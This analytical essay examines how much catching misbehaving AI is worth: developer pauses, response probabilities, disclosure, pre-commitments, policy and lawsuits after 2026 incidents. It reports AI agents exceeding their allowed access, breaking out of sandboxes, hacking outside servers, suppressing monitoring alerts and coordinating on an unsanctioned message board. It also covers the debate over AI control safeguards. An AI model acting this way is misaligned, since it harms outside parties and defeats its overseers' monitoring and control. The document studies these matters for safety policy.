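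| July and August: Anthropic and AISI reported unauthorised actions by Claude models | Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for most of the training | Live monitoring, and agreed practices for outside testers |
| 20 September: an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped the run, and later paused all training and tool use of its most capable models | Until 1 October | A confirmed repair and further security testing |

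Anthropic's decisions in February and April, and OpenAI's pause of its internal model, are the best evidence that r is above zero, because in each case the company acted on something it had found itself, before any public scandal. It is less clear that an alarm caused the later responses. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's own alert, so OpenAI would soon have faced questions even without a monitor. OpenAI's report ties the second pause to the incident of 20 September, but KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* places the decision on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Both the internal detection and the public embarrassment may have contributed to that pause.

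That difference in dates also affects the length of the second pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which fits counting from the day of the incident. The wider pause, counted from 25 September, lasted about six days.

The pauses were also narrower than the headlines suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued in August. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary published on the website LessWrong, describes Anthropic's training pause as similar to OpenAI's but apparently smaller.

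Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a developer withholding a release because of evidence about a model's conduct. OpenAI has since published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it appears to have skipped one version and continued the Astra line.

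None of this amounts to a lasting halt. OpenAI gave up individual models but went on training others. It isolated the weights of the research model behind most of the July attack and decided not to resume training the one from 20 September. If the six responses in the table were independent, seeing no lasting halt among them would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 39 percent. They aren't independent, and nobody had clear evidence of scheming in any of these cases, so a lasting halt may not have been warranted. The record doesn't show how a developer would respond to clear evidence of scheming, which is the case that matters most for a large G.

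### Weak signals before the July attack

The record is much less encouraging when the evidence was ambiguous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe four occasions on which OpenAI could have acted:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unsanctioned message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
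- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down a shared internal service, the security team opened an incident. It removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.
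- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the runs. The agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

Only the last of these led to a response aimed at the agents' conduct. On 5 July the security team acted quickly, but treated the problem as a fault in a service. Its leaders didn't know how significant their colleagues' observations in May were. A response that repairs the wrong thing has a G close to zero, so r should count only responses that deal with the misbehaviour.

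Dividing r into three steps makes it easier to estimate. Someone has to recognise what the alarm means, the news has to reach a person with the power to stop the model, and that person has to decide to stop it. If each step succeeds 70 percent of the time, r is about 34 percent. The message board went unrecognised in July partly because the news from May hadn't been passed on. On 27 June, however, the staff knew about the board and judged it tolerable. Better communication would have helped in July but might not have in June.

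Repeated alarms give a company more chances to respond. If r is 25 percent per alarm, the chance that at least one of four independent alarms leads to a response is 68 percent. But each missed chance reduces G. OpenAI did eventually respond, eight days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is useful evidence about the detection rate d, but the monitors would have prevented the breach only if the team had then stopped the agents. On-call staff had declined to do so after an alert two weeks earlier.

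Anthropic similarly reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Staff who dismiss an alarm aren't necessarily careless, since most alarms may be false. But if pausing an evaluation for a day loses 1 unit of value and could avert a loss of 50, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than a 2 percent chance of being real. By that standard, the decision of 27 June looks like a mistake even without hindsight.

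### Fast detection and slow response

The incident of 20 September shows that fast detection achieves little when nobody acts on it promptly. An agent that was not supposed to have internet access reached a public chatbot and asked it for help with a search task. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

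Detection and acknowledgement therefore took at most 18 of about 168 minutes in total. Making the monitor twice as fast would have saved less than eight minutes. Business Standard reports that the failure of the automatic stop led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. An automatic system can make the people overseeing it less decisive, because they may take its inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

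How much harm a delayed response would fail to avert depends on when the harm would occur. Suppose, as in the running example, an immediate response would avert 300 units of harm. This run would do 60 of these at a steady rate over the next three hours. The other 240 are later harm from related models, which the developer can avert by learning from the catch. Responding after 18 minutes averts 294 units, and responding after 168 minutes averts 244. With the other values unchanged, the break-even probability rises only from 0.96 to 1.07 percent.

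If the proportions are reversed, so that 240 of the 300 units are immediate, the benefit falls from 276 units to 76 and the break-even rises from 1.0 to 1.65 percent. A model that is copying files or attacking someone's servers is closer to this case. On 20 September the agent only sent a series of questions to a chatbot, so the delay probably did little direct damage, but it is a bad sign for a case in which minutes count.

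Developers are trying to respond faster by letting software act first. Anthropic's new monitor for evaluations blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, and OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the alert to a human is the essential part, because if the monitor only blocked the action, no one would examine the attempt. An automatic stop can prevent immediate harm, but people still have to decide what to do about the model.

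A company can measure some of this with drills, much as it measures detection by staging forbidden acts. If it sends its on-call staff 30 realistic alarms without warning, and they stop the run in time 18 times, that suggests an r of about 0.6 for stopping a run. A drill while the automatic stop is switched off would be especially informative. But drills can't show whether executives would give up a profitable release.

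### Pairing r with the right G

A pause by itself prevents only the harm that would have happened during it. Any further benefit depends on what the developer changes before resuming.

The first OpenAI pause produced stricter isolation and wider monitoring. A few weeks later an agent got past the new isolation and reached the internet, though the monitoring caught it quickly. During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the company says it has fixed. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, a change that outlasted the pause and that the company intends to keep until it considers its safeguards adequate. Harm averted by this change belongs in G even if it would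 have occurred months after the restart.

Outsiders have less reason to be sure that the repairs worked. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the organizations had not verified the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

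Retraining could avert more harm, because it might change what models try to do. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the July attack, with tempting security infrastructure nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into that infrastructure in 56 percent of tests, while Astra did so in none. The difference suggests that the July evidence was worth having. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about, after strengthening alignment training against similar behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic admits in an assessment of its own incidents that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has added tests aimed at it.

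thezvi makes a more fundamental objection in discussing OpenAI's internal model from July. OpenAI resumed using the model with better monitoring, and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions. On this view the safeguards mostly catch attempts and do little about the model's readiness to make them, so a more capable successor will find new ways out. If that is right, G includes the benefit of better containment for a while, but not the much larger benefit of correcting the model.

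A developer therefore has to estimate r and G for the same response. Suppose 40 percent of true alarms come with clear evidence and 60 percent are ambiguous, and the developer acts on 90 percent of the clear ones and 20 percent of the ambiguous ones. Then r is 0.48, close to the 0.5 in the running example. But the record of 2026 supports a figure like that only for short pauses, and the example's G of 300 may require a more drastic response.

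| Response assumed | r | G | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short pause, with the benefit of a lasting halt | 0.5 | 300 | 0.95% |
| Short pause, with its own benefit | 0.5 | 60 | 1.7% |
| Lasting halt, with its own probability | 0.05 | 300 | 1.8% |

The other values come from the running example, with K kept at 20 for simplicity. The first row mistakenly pairs a likely response with a benefit that only an unlikely response would bring, and that mistake accounts for nearly all the apparent value of detection. In the other two rows, detection lowers the break-even only slightly from 2 percent, the figure for prevention alone. A large G is reasonable for a short pause when the developer uses the pause to make lasting changes, but the expected benefit of those changes has to justify it.

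### Committing in advance

When a company has just caught its model misbehaving, stopping would certainly set the company back right away, while the benefit is uncertain and goes partly to other people. The staff deciding may be close to a deadline, and they can usually find an innocent explanation for the evidence. These pressures are a reason to decide in advance what evidence will lead to what response, before anyone knows which project would suffer.

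OpenAI's August announcement included a rule of this kind. When its monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt now leads to a pause by default. If the rule had existed in June, the on-call staff would have had to show that the alert was false to avoid a pause, and they probably couldn't have, because the activity was real.

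Because the rule calls for a brief, reversible pause, it also avoids committing OpenAI to a more drastic response than the evidence justifies. Yet if the alert on 20 September was of the highest priority, the response took about five times as long as the rule allows. OpenAI had committed to the pause but hadn't made sure staff knew what to do when the automatic stop failed.

Researchers at Redwood Research have proposed a far more demanding minimum policy for a developer that finds evidence of scheming in a production model, meaning conduct as serious as a real attempt to escape or to sabotage research during normal use. The developer would have to disclose the finding publicly and stop virtually all use of every model of similar or greater capability. It could resume only if an independent group with AI safety expertise and no conflict of interest believes that using the model is the developer's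 best way to reduce risk. This condition would apply even to a new model in which the developer believes it has fixed the cause. Before resuming, the developer would have to publish the decision, the reasons for it and the group members' names.

OpenAI met parts of this standard in 2026. It disclosed its role in the July attack the day after discovering it. But it decided for itself when to resume, and it didn't announce the 1 October restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It also kept its customer products running. The company could fairly reply that the policy didn't apply, because the July attack happened in an evaluation with reduced safeguards and probably came from rule-breaking in pursuit of a task. The policy more plausibly covers the internal model that OpenAI paused in July, which broke out of its restrictions during internal use, though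 apparently only to publish its results.

These cases show a weakness in any such commitment, which is that someone has to decide whether the evidence meets the trigger. A company reluctant to halt can spend months disputing whether the model was scheming. A trigger based on conduct, such as a model's unauthorised access to an outside system, is easier to apply. But it would also apply to overzealous models, and halting all similar models would often be disproportionate in those cases. It would make sense to combine the two triggers. Any serious misconduct would automatically lead to a short pause, and independent reviewers would then judge whether the evidence points to scheming and warrants a longer halt.

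Redwood's requirement of independent agreement matters most at the restart. By then, the pressure to resume has been building for weeks, and the company that wants to resume also judges whether it has fixed the problem. The researchers themselves doubted that companies would be this responsible.

### Commercial pressure and withdrawn promises

Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to make it safe. Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer without such a lead may avert little of the total loss by pausing while its rivals continue. This argument against pausing is weaker for harm from the developer's own misaligned model, because a pause averts that harm whatever its rivals do.

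The withdrawal shows that a voluntary commitment can disappear before anyone needs it. Suppose a developer has an 80 percent chance of ordering a lasting halt if a promise is in force, and a 20 percent chance if not. If there is a 60 percent chance that the promise will still be in force when the evidence arrives, r is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 percent. Someone who assumed the promise would last would use 80 percent.

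Anthropic paused evaluations and some training that summer even without the pledge, so its r for limited responses didn't depend on the pledge. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for expected stock market listings at the time, and their different approaches could have put their releases on different schedules.

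OpenAI's record is some evidence that it would act on what its safeguards detect, at least sometimes. It slowed Astra as its framework required, and it says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In remarks quoted by thezvi, Sam Altman said in August that safety mattered more than any company's momentum. The delays are better evidence than the remarks, but they lasted weeks, and a developer that expects to resume soon risks much less of its competitive position than one that might have to withdraw its main product for a year.

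Before crediting a developer with a lasting halt, an assessor should therefore ask who else would know that the trigger had been met, and whether they could object to a restart. If only the developer would know, its promise should raise r very little.

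## Estimating the value of the evidence to governments and other developers

Evidence from a caught attempt can be worth far more to society than to the developer that caught it. Several companies train similar models by similar methods, so a fault in one model is evidence about the others. A developer that tells nobody about the attempt can still learn from it, but its rivals, governments and the owners of the systems the model reached can't.

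### Whose losses count

The break-even formula gives different answers depending on whose losses L and G include. In the running example with a short pause as the response, G is 60 and the pause costs K, or 20. Suppose the company would bear only a fifth of any harm its model did, so that its own L is 20 and its own G is 12. (Unsourced figures in this section are invented for illustration.) The pause costs more than 12, so it isn't worthwhile for the company even if the company is certain that its model is misaligned. Evidence is therefore worth nothing to the company, and its break-even is the prevention-only figure, 1/(0.5 × 20), or 10 percent. A regulator that counts everyone's losses, and expects the company to respond to half of its alarms anyway, gets a break-even of 1.7 percent.

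Suppose four rivals have similar models. As in the earlier example of related models, each rival's model has a 60 percent chance of sharing whatever made the caught model misaligned, and otherwise a 5 percent chance of being misaligned for a different reason. If the caught model is misaligned, each rival's model therefore has a 62 percent chance of being misaligned too. A pause by one rival would then be worth 0.62 × 60 − 20, or 17.2 units, and pauses by all four would be worth 68.8 units.

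That gain depends on the company disclosing the catch, the rivals believing it, and the rivals acting on it. If the chances are 50, 70 and 50 percent, the expected gain is only 17.5 percent of the full amount.

| What the calculation counts | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- |
| The company's own losses | 10% |
| Everyone's losses, if the evidence stays inside the company | 1.7% |
| The same, plus rivals' responses, with chances of 50, 70 and 50 percent | 1.6% |
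| The same, with a 90 percent chance at each step | 1.3% |

The table assumes that the company clears up false alarms before disclosing anything. Most of the difference comes from counting the public's losses rather than from sharing the evidence, because this monitor also blocks half the harm. Sharing matters more for a monitor that blocks nothing. Its break-even would be 12.6 percent if the evidence stayed inside the company, and 3.6 percent if it were shared, with a 90 percent chance at each step.

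### Evidence that makes joint restraint acceptable

A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so shared evidence can also make pausing less damaging if it leads them all to pause. Suppose each developer loses 20 units by pausing alone and 5 by pausing with the others, and either kind of pause averts 12 units of its own losses if its model is misaligned. Then no developer should pause alone, but a joint pause is worthwhile for any developer whose credence that its model is misaligned is above 5/12, or about 42 percent.

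Suppose a catch raises one company's credence that its model is misaligned to 90 percent. If the company keeps quiet, a rival whose credence about its own model is 5 percent has no reason to join a pause. If the rival sees the evidence and believes it, its credence rises to 56 percent (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5), and both companies would accept a joint pause. Each might still do better by continuing while the other stopped, so they would also need a way to check on each other.

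Joint restraint came under active discussion in September 2026, when leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that AI-related stocks fell worldwide in response. Competition law, which restricts agreements among rivals, is one obstacle to a joint slowdown. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, Senator Josh Hawley rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies and any role for them in writing the rules. Companies could use an agreement to slow down as cover for protecting their position. Evidence that outsiders can examine would help governments tell a justified joint pause from a cartel.

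### "After detection—what?"

Arms control faced the same problem long before AI. In 1961, while governments were arguing about how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought they were neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. In a 1960 study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he had argued that the risk of detection might not deter a violator unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains.

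Brad Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, describes what Iklé thought could follow when a violation is detected. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to be hard to sustain, because an injured country might have other policies it didn't want to jeopardise. He had little faith in world opinion because he thought people would forget too quickly. He also separated military measures that restore the situation that existed before the agreement from measures that leave the violator worse off. A violator that expects only the first kind can gain by going undetected and has little to lose, because being caught would only return it to where it started.

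The same distinction applies to an AI developer that neglects its safeguards. If an incident only forces it to repair its test environment, it ends up about where a careful developer would have been from the start, and it has saved time in between. A penalty would make neglect less attractive, but penalizing every discovered incident would also give developers a reason not to look for them. It would be better to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

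Evidence also has to persuade people who would rather not act. Iklé wanted it to seem "authoritative and impartial" to the public. Brad Roberts recounts that in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, in what became known as the "Yellow Rain" allegations. It failed to build support for them, and many of its friends stopped trusting its evidence. He adds that other governments must sometimes find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. AI companies face a similar temptation. A developer's admission that its model attacked someone is easy to believe because it is embarrassing, but a rival can believe it and still conclude that the fault was unique to that developer.

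### What followed detected nuclear violations

By 2001 Brad Roberts could point to two cases in which the violation was beyond dispute, Iraq and North Korea. The UN Security Council at first agreed unanimously that Iraq's banned weapons had to be eliminated, and it backed its inspectors there for several years. Then some of its permanent members began to put resuming the oil trade first. After the inspection body's confrontations with Baghdad, the Council created a new one, but the new body had not yet sent an inspector into Iraq when Roberts wrote.

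North Korea agreed in 1994 to trade away its alleged nuclear weapons programme for other benefits. The main alternatives were sanctions, which China opposed, and a war that neither China nor Russia would support. Four years later, North Korea was accused of new weapons activity. The response still had some value, since the American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to bring about the agreement. But Brad Roberts found few examples of anyone restoring compliance without a change of regime.

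He also noticed that countries cared mainly about violations near them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq. A developer may likewise ignore an attempt caught at another company if it sees no way its own models could develop the same fault. This is a reason for disclosures to include the training methods that may have caused the behaviour.

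In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (2012), Patrick Roberts examined the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity. The IAEA appeared to meet its formal goals for timely detection in all four, but it detected the violation only in North Korea. He too found no consensus on how to respond when a country is caught breaking the rules.

Four cases are too few to estimate r, and the comparison is probably too pessimistic for AI. A state can defy the Security Council if the major powers disagree, whereas a company in California must answer to courts, regulators and investors. But the nuclear record shows that the response probability can stay low even when observers are nearly certain of a violation, particularly when a response would require some sacrifice from the responders.

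### The policy responses of 2026

The incidents of 2026 drew several responses from governments and campaigners. The table shows separately what links each response to the incidents and whether the response is binding.

| Response | Link to the incidents | Binding? | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition letter to the Senate, 16 September | Cites "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" | No; asks for binding rules | Whistleblowers' accounts |
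| US–China incident channel, 25 September | A channel for AI incidents | No | A summit that also dealt with tariffs |
| White House accord, 29 September | Mainly its timing | No | Developers' own calls to slow down |
| Senate bill S. 5601, 29 September | Timing; the sponsors cite theft and insider threats | Only if it becomes law | An earlier bill from June |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill, October | The sponsors cite cyberattacks by AI agents | Only if it becomes law | Voters' anxiety about AI before the midterm elections |
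| Federal agencies' incident practices, 16 October | Their subject is agents' uninstructed actions | No | A 2025 White House plan and a May workshop |
| California's suit against OpenAI, 16 November | Rests on the July attack | Yes, if a court grants the orders | Existing state lawsuits over ChatGPT |

The letter, whose signatories include Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, uses the incidents most directly. ARI (2026) asks the Senate for enforceable safety standards set by government and mandatory independent audits. It cites the whistleblowers' accounts as a second reason to act, so the incidents are only part of its argument.

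Other explanations are stronger for the US–China and White House agreements. Axios reported that the US–China channel was part of a wider dialogue on AI that the two governments agreed to after a summit. The president and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which promises internal controls and outside auditors. The president called it "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at a Senate hearing the next day that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound.

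S. 5601 would make some of the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report acute national security risks within 72 hours. Its history suggests that it was not a response to the July attack. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), one sponsor justified it by pointing to adversaries trying to steal American technology, and the notification system grew out of a bill the other sponsor had introduced in June. S. 5601's reporting rules mostly concern the security of the supplier's own models. An agent that broke into somebody else's system might fall under the 72-hour rule only if it posed an acute risk to national security.

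Three US agencies issued the incident practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They are the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The practices cover incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, which closely matches the July attack. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the practices to a White House plan of July 2025 and a workshop in May 2026, so the agencies had begun before the attack, though it may have changed the contents or sped up the work. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier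 AI systems* (2026) calls the practices the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the isolated environments in which developers test models.

Liability under the Hawley–Murphy bill depends more plainly on what agents did. The bill would make people who knowingly run an AI agent liable if the agent recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers liable if they fail to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A law that punished only developers who knew would give them a reason not to look for evidence that their agents could hack. Including developers who "had reason to know" weakens that incentive.

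### California's suit

California's suit against OpenAI is the best evidence that an incident can lead to binding measures. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

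AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta describing the July attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". That number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The cases are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations quite differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models, or to give up profits, would probably matter more.

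No court has ruled on the claims yet. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major developer has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack first, so a state could probably have sued over it even if OpenAI had monitored nothing. OpenAI's records added the other incidents, which let Bonta argue that July was part of a pattern. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. The logs and reviews therefore strengthened the case, and only that much of the response can be credited to them.

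A developer's lawyers will see that if every published finding can become an allegation in a lawsuit, the company's safest course is to publish less. A successful suit could therefore make developers across the industry less likely to disclose findings. A court could limit this effect by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

### The president's resistance

Binding federal rules were still only proposals when California sued. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing rules that would require AI developers to take reasonable care and let the commerce secretary send in government auditors. Reuters judged that any such measure was unlikely to pass. President Trump said the same week that existing authorities gave officials adequate tools, and he has repeatedly rejected further regulation, saying it could hold back American technology.

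California's suit offers him some support, since the state is using existing law. But it doesn't yet show that existing powers are adequate, because a suit comes after the harm, and this one depends on whether a judge will apply general consumer and nuisance law to AI model testing.

The reasons for the Senate's sudden interest are also mixed. Reuters ties the growing alarm to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) mentions both rogue agents and voters' anxiety as background to another bill, from three Democratic senators. Congressman Nathaniel Moran had already proposed mandatory incident reports in June, before the July attack (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on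 artificial intelligence*).

An estimate should subtract all this. If the chance of a binding federal rule within a year was 10 percent before July and 15 percent afterwards, the incidents account for at most five percentage points. If the rule would avert 1,000 units of harm, those five points are worth 50 units. If the public would have learned of most of the incidents without any developer's monitoring, detection might account for only a fifth of that, or 10 units. This is still ten times the cost of the monitor in the running example, but only 1 percent of the harm the rule would avert.

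### Evidence that arrived late

Disclosure must come in time to be useful. Australia is the clearest example of a government that lacked evidence it could have acted on. California's complaint says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company. The piece also lists the online portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia, among the affected systems.

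OpenAI knew about the evidence for less than the full 84 days before it notified the Australian agency. According to press reports, the company made its own discovery in August. Counting 84 days from a date in June puts the notification between 24 August and 22 September, so OpenAI kept the evidence to itself for at most seven and a half weeks. For the rest of the 84 days, it had failed to detect what had happened. Both parts of the delay affected the agency in the same way, because it could not check its logs, replace exposed credentials or warn anyone until it knew.

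Suppose the agency could avert 30 units of harm if it learned of a breach at once, and that this amount halves every two weeks as the data spread. After 84 days it could avert less than half a unit. Part of that delay is the time taken to discover the breach, which a better monitor would shorten, and the rest is the time taken to tell the agency, which a duty to notify would shorten.

Anthropic and Google were slow too. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta also says OpenAI failed to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents.

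Moran's bill would give developers of the most advanced models seven days from discovery to report dangerous activity. That deadline would have helped in the Australian case, but in the Philadelphia case it would not have started until somebody found the tip. Reports would go to the US Department of Commerce, which would then have to pass the warning on to a foreign agency. The federal practices include coordination with affected parties, but it is voluntary. A writer in TechRadar, whose company sells security services, complains that the practices contain little for organisations that found an AI agent in their systems without having chosen to run one. He has an interest in that complaint, but it is fair, because those organisations hold logs that the agent couldn't alter and could often use them to confirm or refute a developer's account.

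### Whether a blocked attempt persuades anyone

Even if a developer promptly discloses an incident that a safeguard stopped, people may dismiss it because no harm occurred. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit uses this worry to argue against some safeguards.

Kulveit argues that society already resists a takeover by any single agent in many ways, so if a misaligned AI broke out, something would usually stop it, and the damage would serve as a warning. In his view, safeguards inside a company remove these medium-sized accidents. They leave only blocked attempts, which the company would describe vaguely as a success for its safety systems, and the rare attempts that no safeguard can stop. He compares such safeguards to a dam that holds back ordinary floods. People feel safe and build closer to the river, so the largest flood does more damage than it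 would have done without the dam. He also points to aviation, where known problems became a matter of public regulation only after people died.

Ryan Greenblatt accepted the concern in the comments on the post but doubted that it makes safeguards harmful overall. He thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. His main reply was that a capable misaligned AI might sabotage research or secretly run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, and neither would cause a visible accident. In such cases, if the company doesn't catch the model internally, no one will. He allowed that an escape might provoke a stronger reaction if caught late, but thought it could easily go unnoticed.

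Suppose a strong public response would avert 1,000 units of later harm. An accident that comes to light has a 30 percent chance of producing this response, and a disclosed blocked attempt has a 5 percent chance. An accident that is certain to come to light is then worth 300 units as a warning, while a blocked attempt that the company discloses 90 percent of the time is worth 45. Blocking the accident therefore makes things worse unless the accident itself would have done more than 255 units of harm. But if the accident had only a 10 percent chance of coming to light, as might be true of sabotage, it would be worth 30 units as a warning, and blocking it would be better even if it did no harm.

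Kulveit's argument is therefore strongest for clumsy models that cause visible trouble and weakest for scheming ones, which are the main reason for wanting a detector. Acting on it also means accepting harm to people who never agreed to serve as a warning. One commenter called it naively evil to let the world walk knowingly into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit answered, correctly, that he wasn't advocating deliberately causing accidents, but anyone who removed a safeguard on his reasoning would be choosing to let some happen, without being able to control how large they were.

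### Complacency after near misses

Research on organisations gives Kulveit some support. For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather, and those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk.

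In these near misses, the spacecraft survived by luck, so confidence in the manager was a mistake. When a monitor stops a model, some extra confidence in the monitor is justified, but it shouldn't extend to the model, whose attempt is evidence that it will try again. A disclosure could help prevent misplaced confidence in the model by describing what the model attempted, how far it got and what would have happened without the safeguard, before reporting the safeguard's success.

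The incidents of 2026 are only a weak test of whether blocked attempts persuade people. TechRadar counts about half of the incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October as having reached an outside party, and the political response has focused on one of those. That fits Kulveit's view that the public reacts to harm. But Anthropic was more candid than he predicted, disclosing breaches that two of the affected organisations had not noticed, though only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had drawn attention to the subject. Some evidence that involved no victim has also been influential, such as the suppressed monitoring alerts in Bonta's complaint, but only alongside a real attack.

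The same record also weakens the case for accidents as warnings. The July attack was a real breach by hundreds of agents, and about as clear an example as possible of the medium-sized warning Kulveit had in mind. Four months later, it had led to a lawsuit, several bills and much voluntary guidance, but no binding federal rule. If a public accident has such a modest effect, letting one through achieves less than the 30 percent in the example suggests.

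### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can get evidence without waiting for an accident or for a developer to volunteer it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a government that wants evidence before regulating AI should first adopt rules that produce it. They list 15 regulatory goals of this kind. They also warn that demands for more evidence have been used to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. A developer that controls the evidence about its models is well placed to use the same tactic, because it can demand proof that only it could supply.

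A reporting rule is easier to justify than a ban or a compulsory pause because it places little burden on a well-behaved developer and doesn't require agreement on how likely misalignment is. The federal practices already contain a possible basis for such a rule. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that they use "near-miss" to mean an event that stopped short of an incident but was about to become one or foreseeably could have. That would cover many blocked attempts. The agencies ask developers to share both near misses and incidents with the government, and to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

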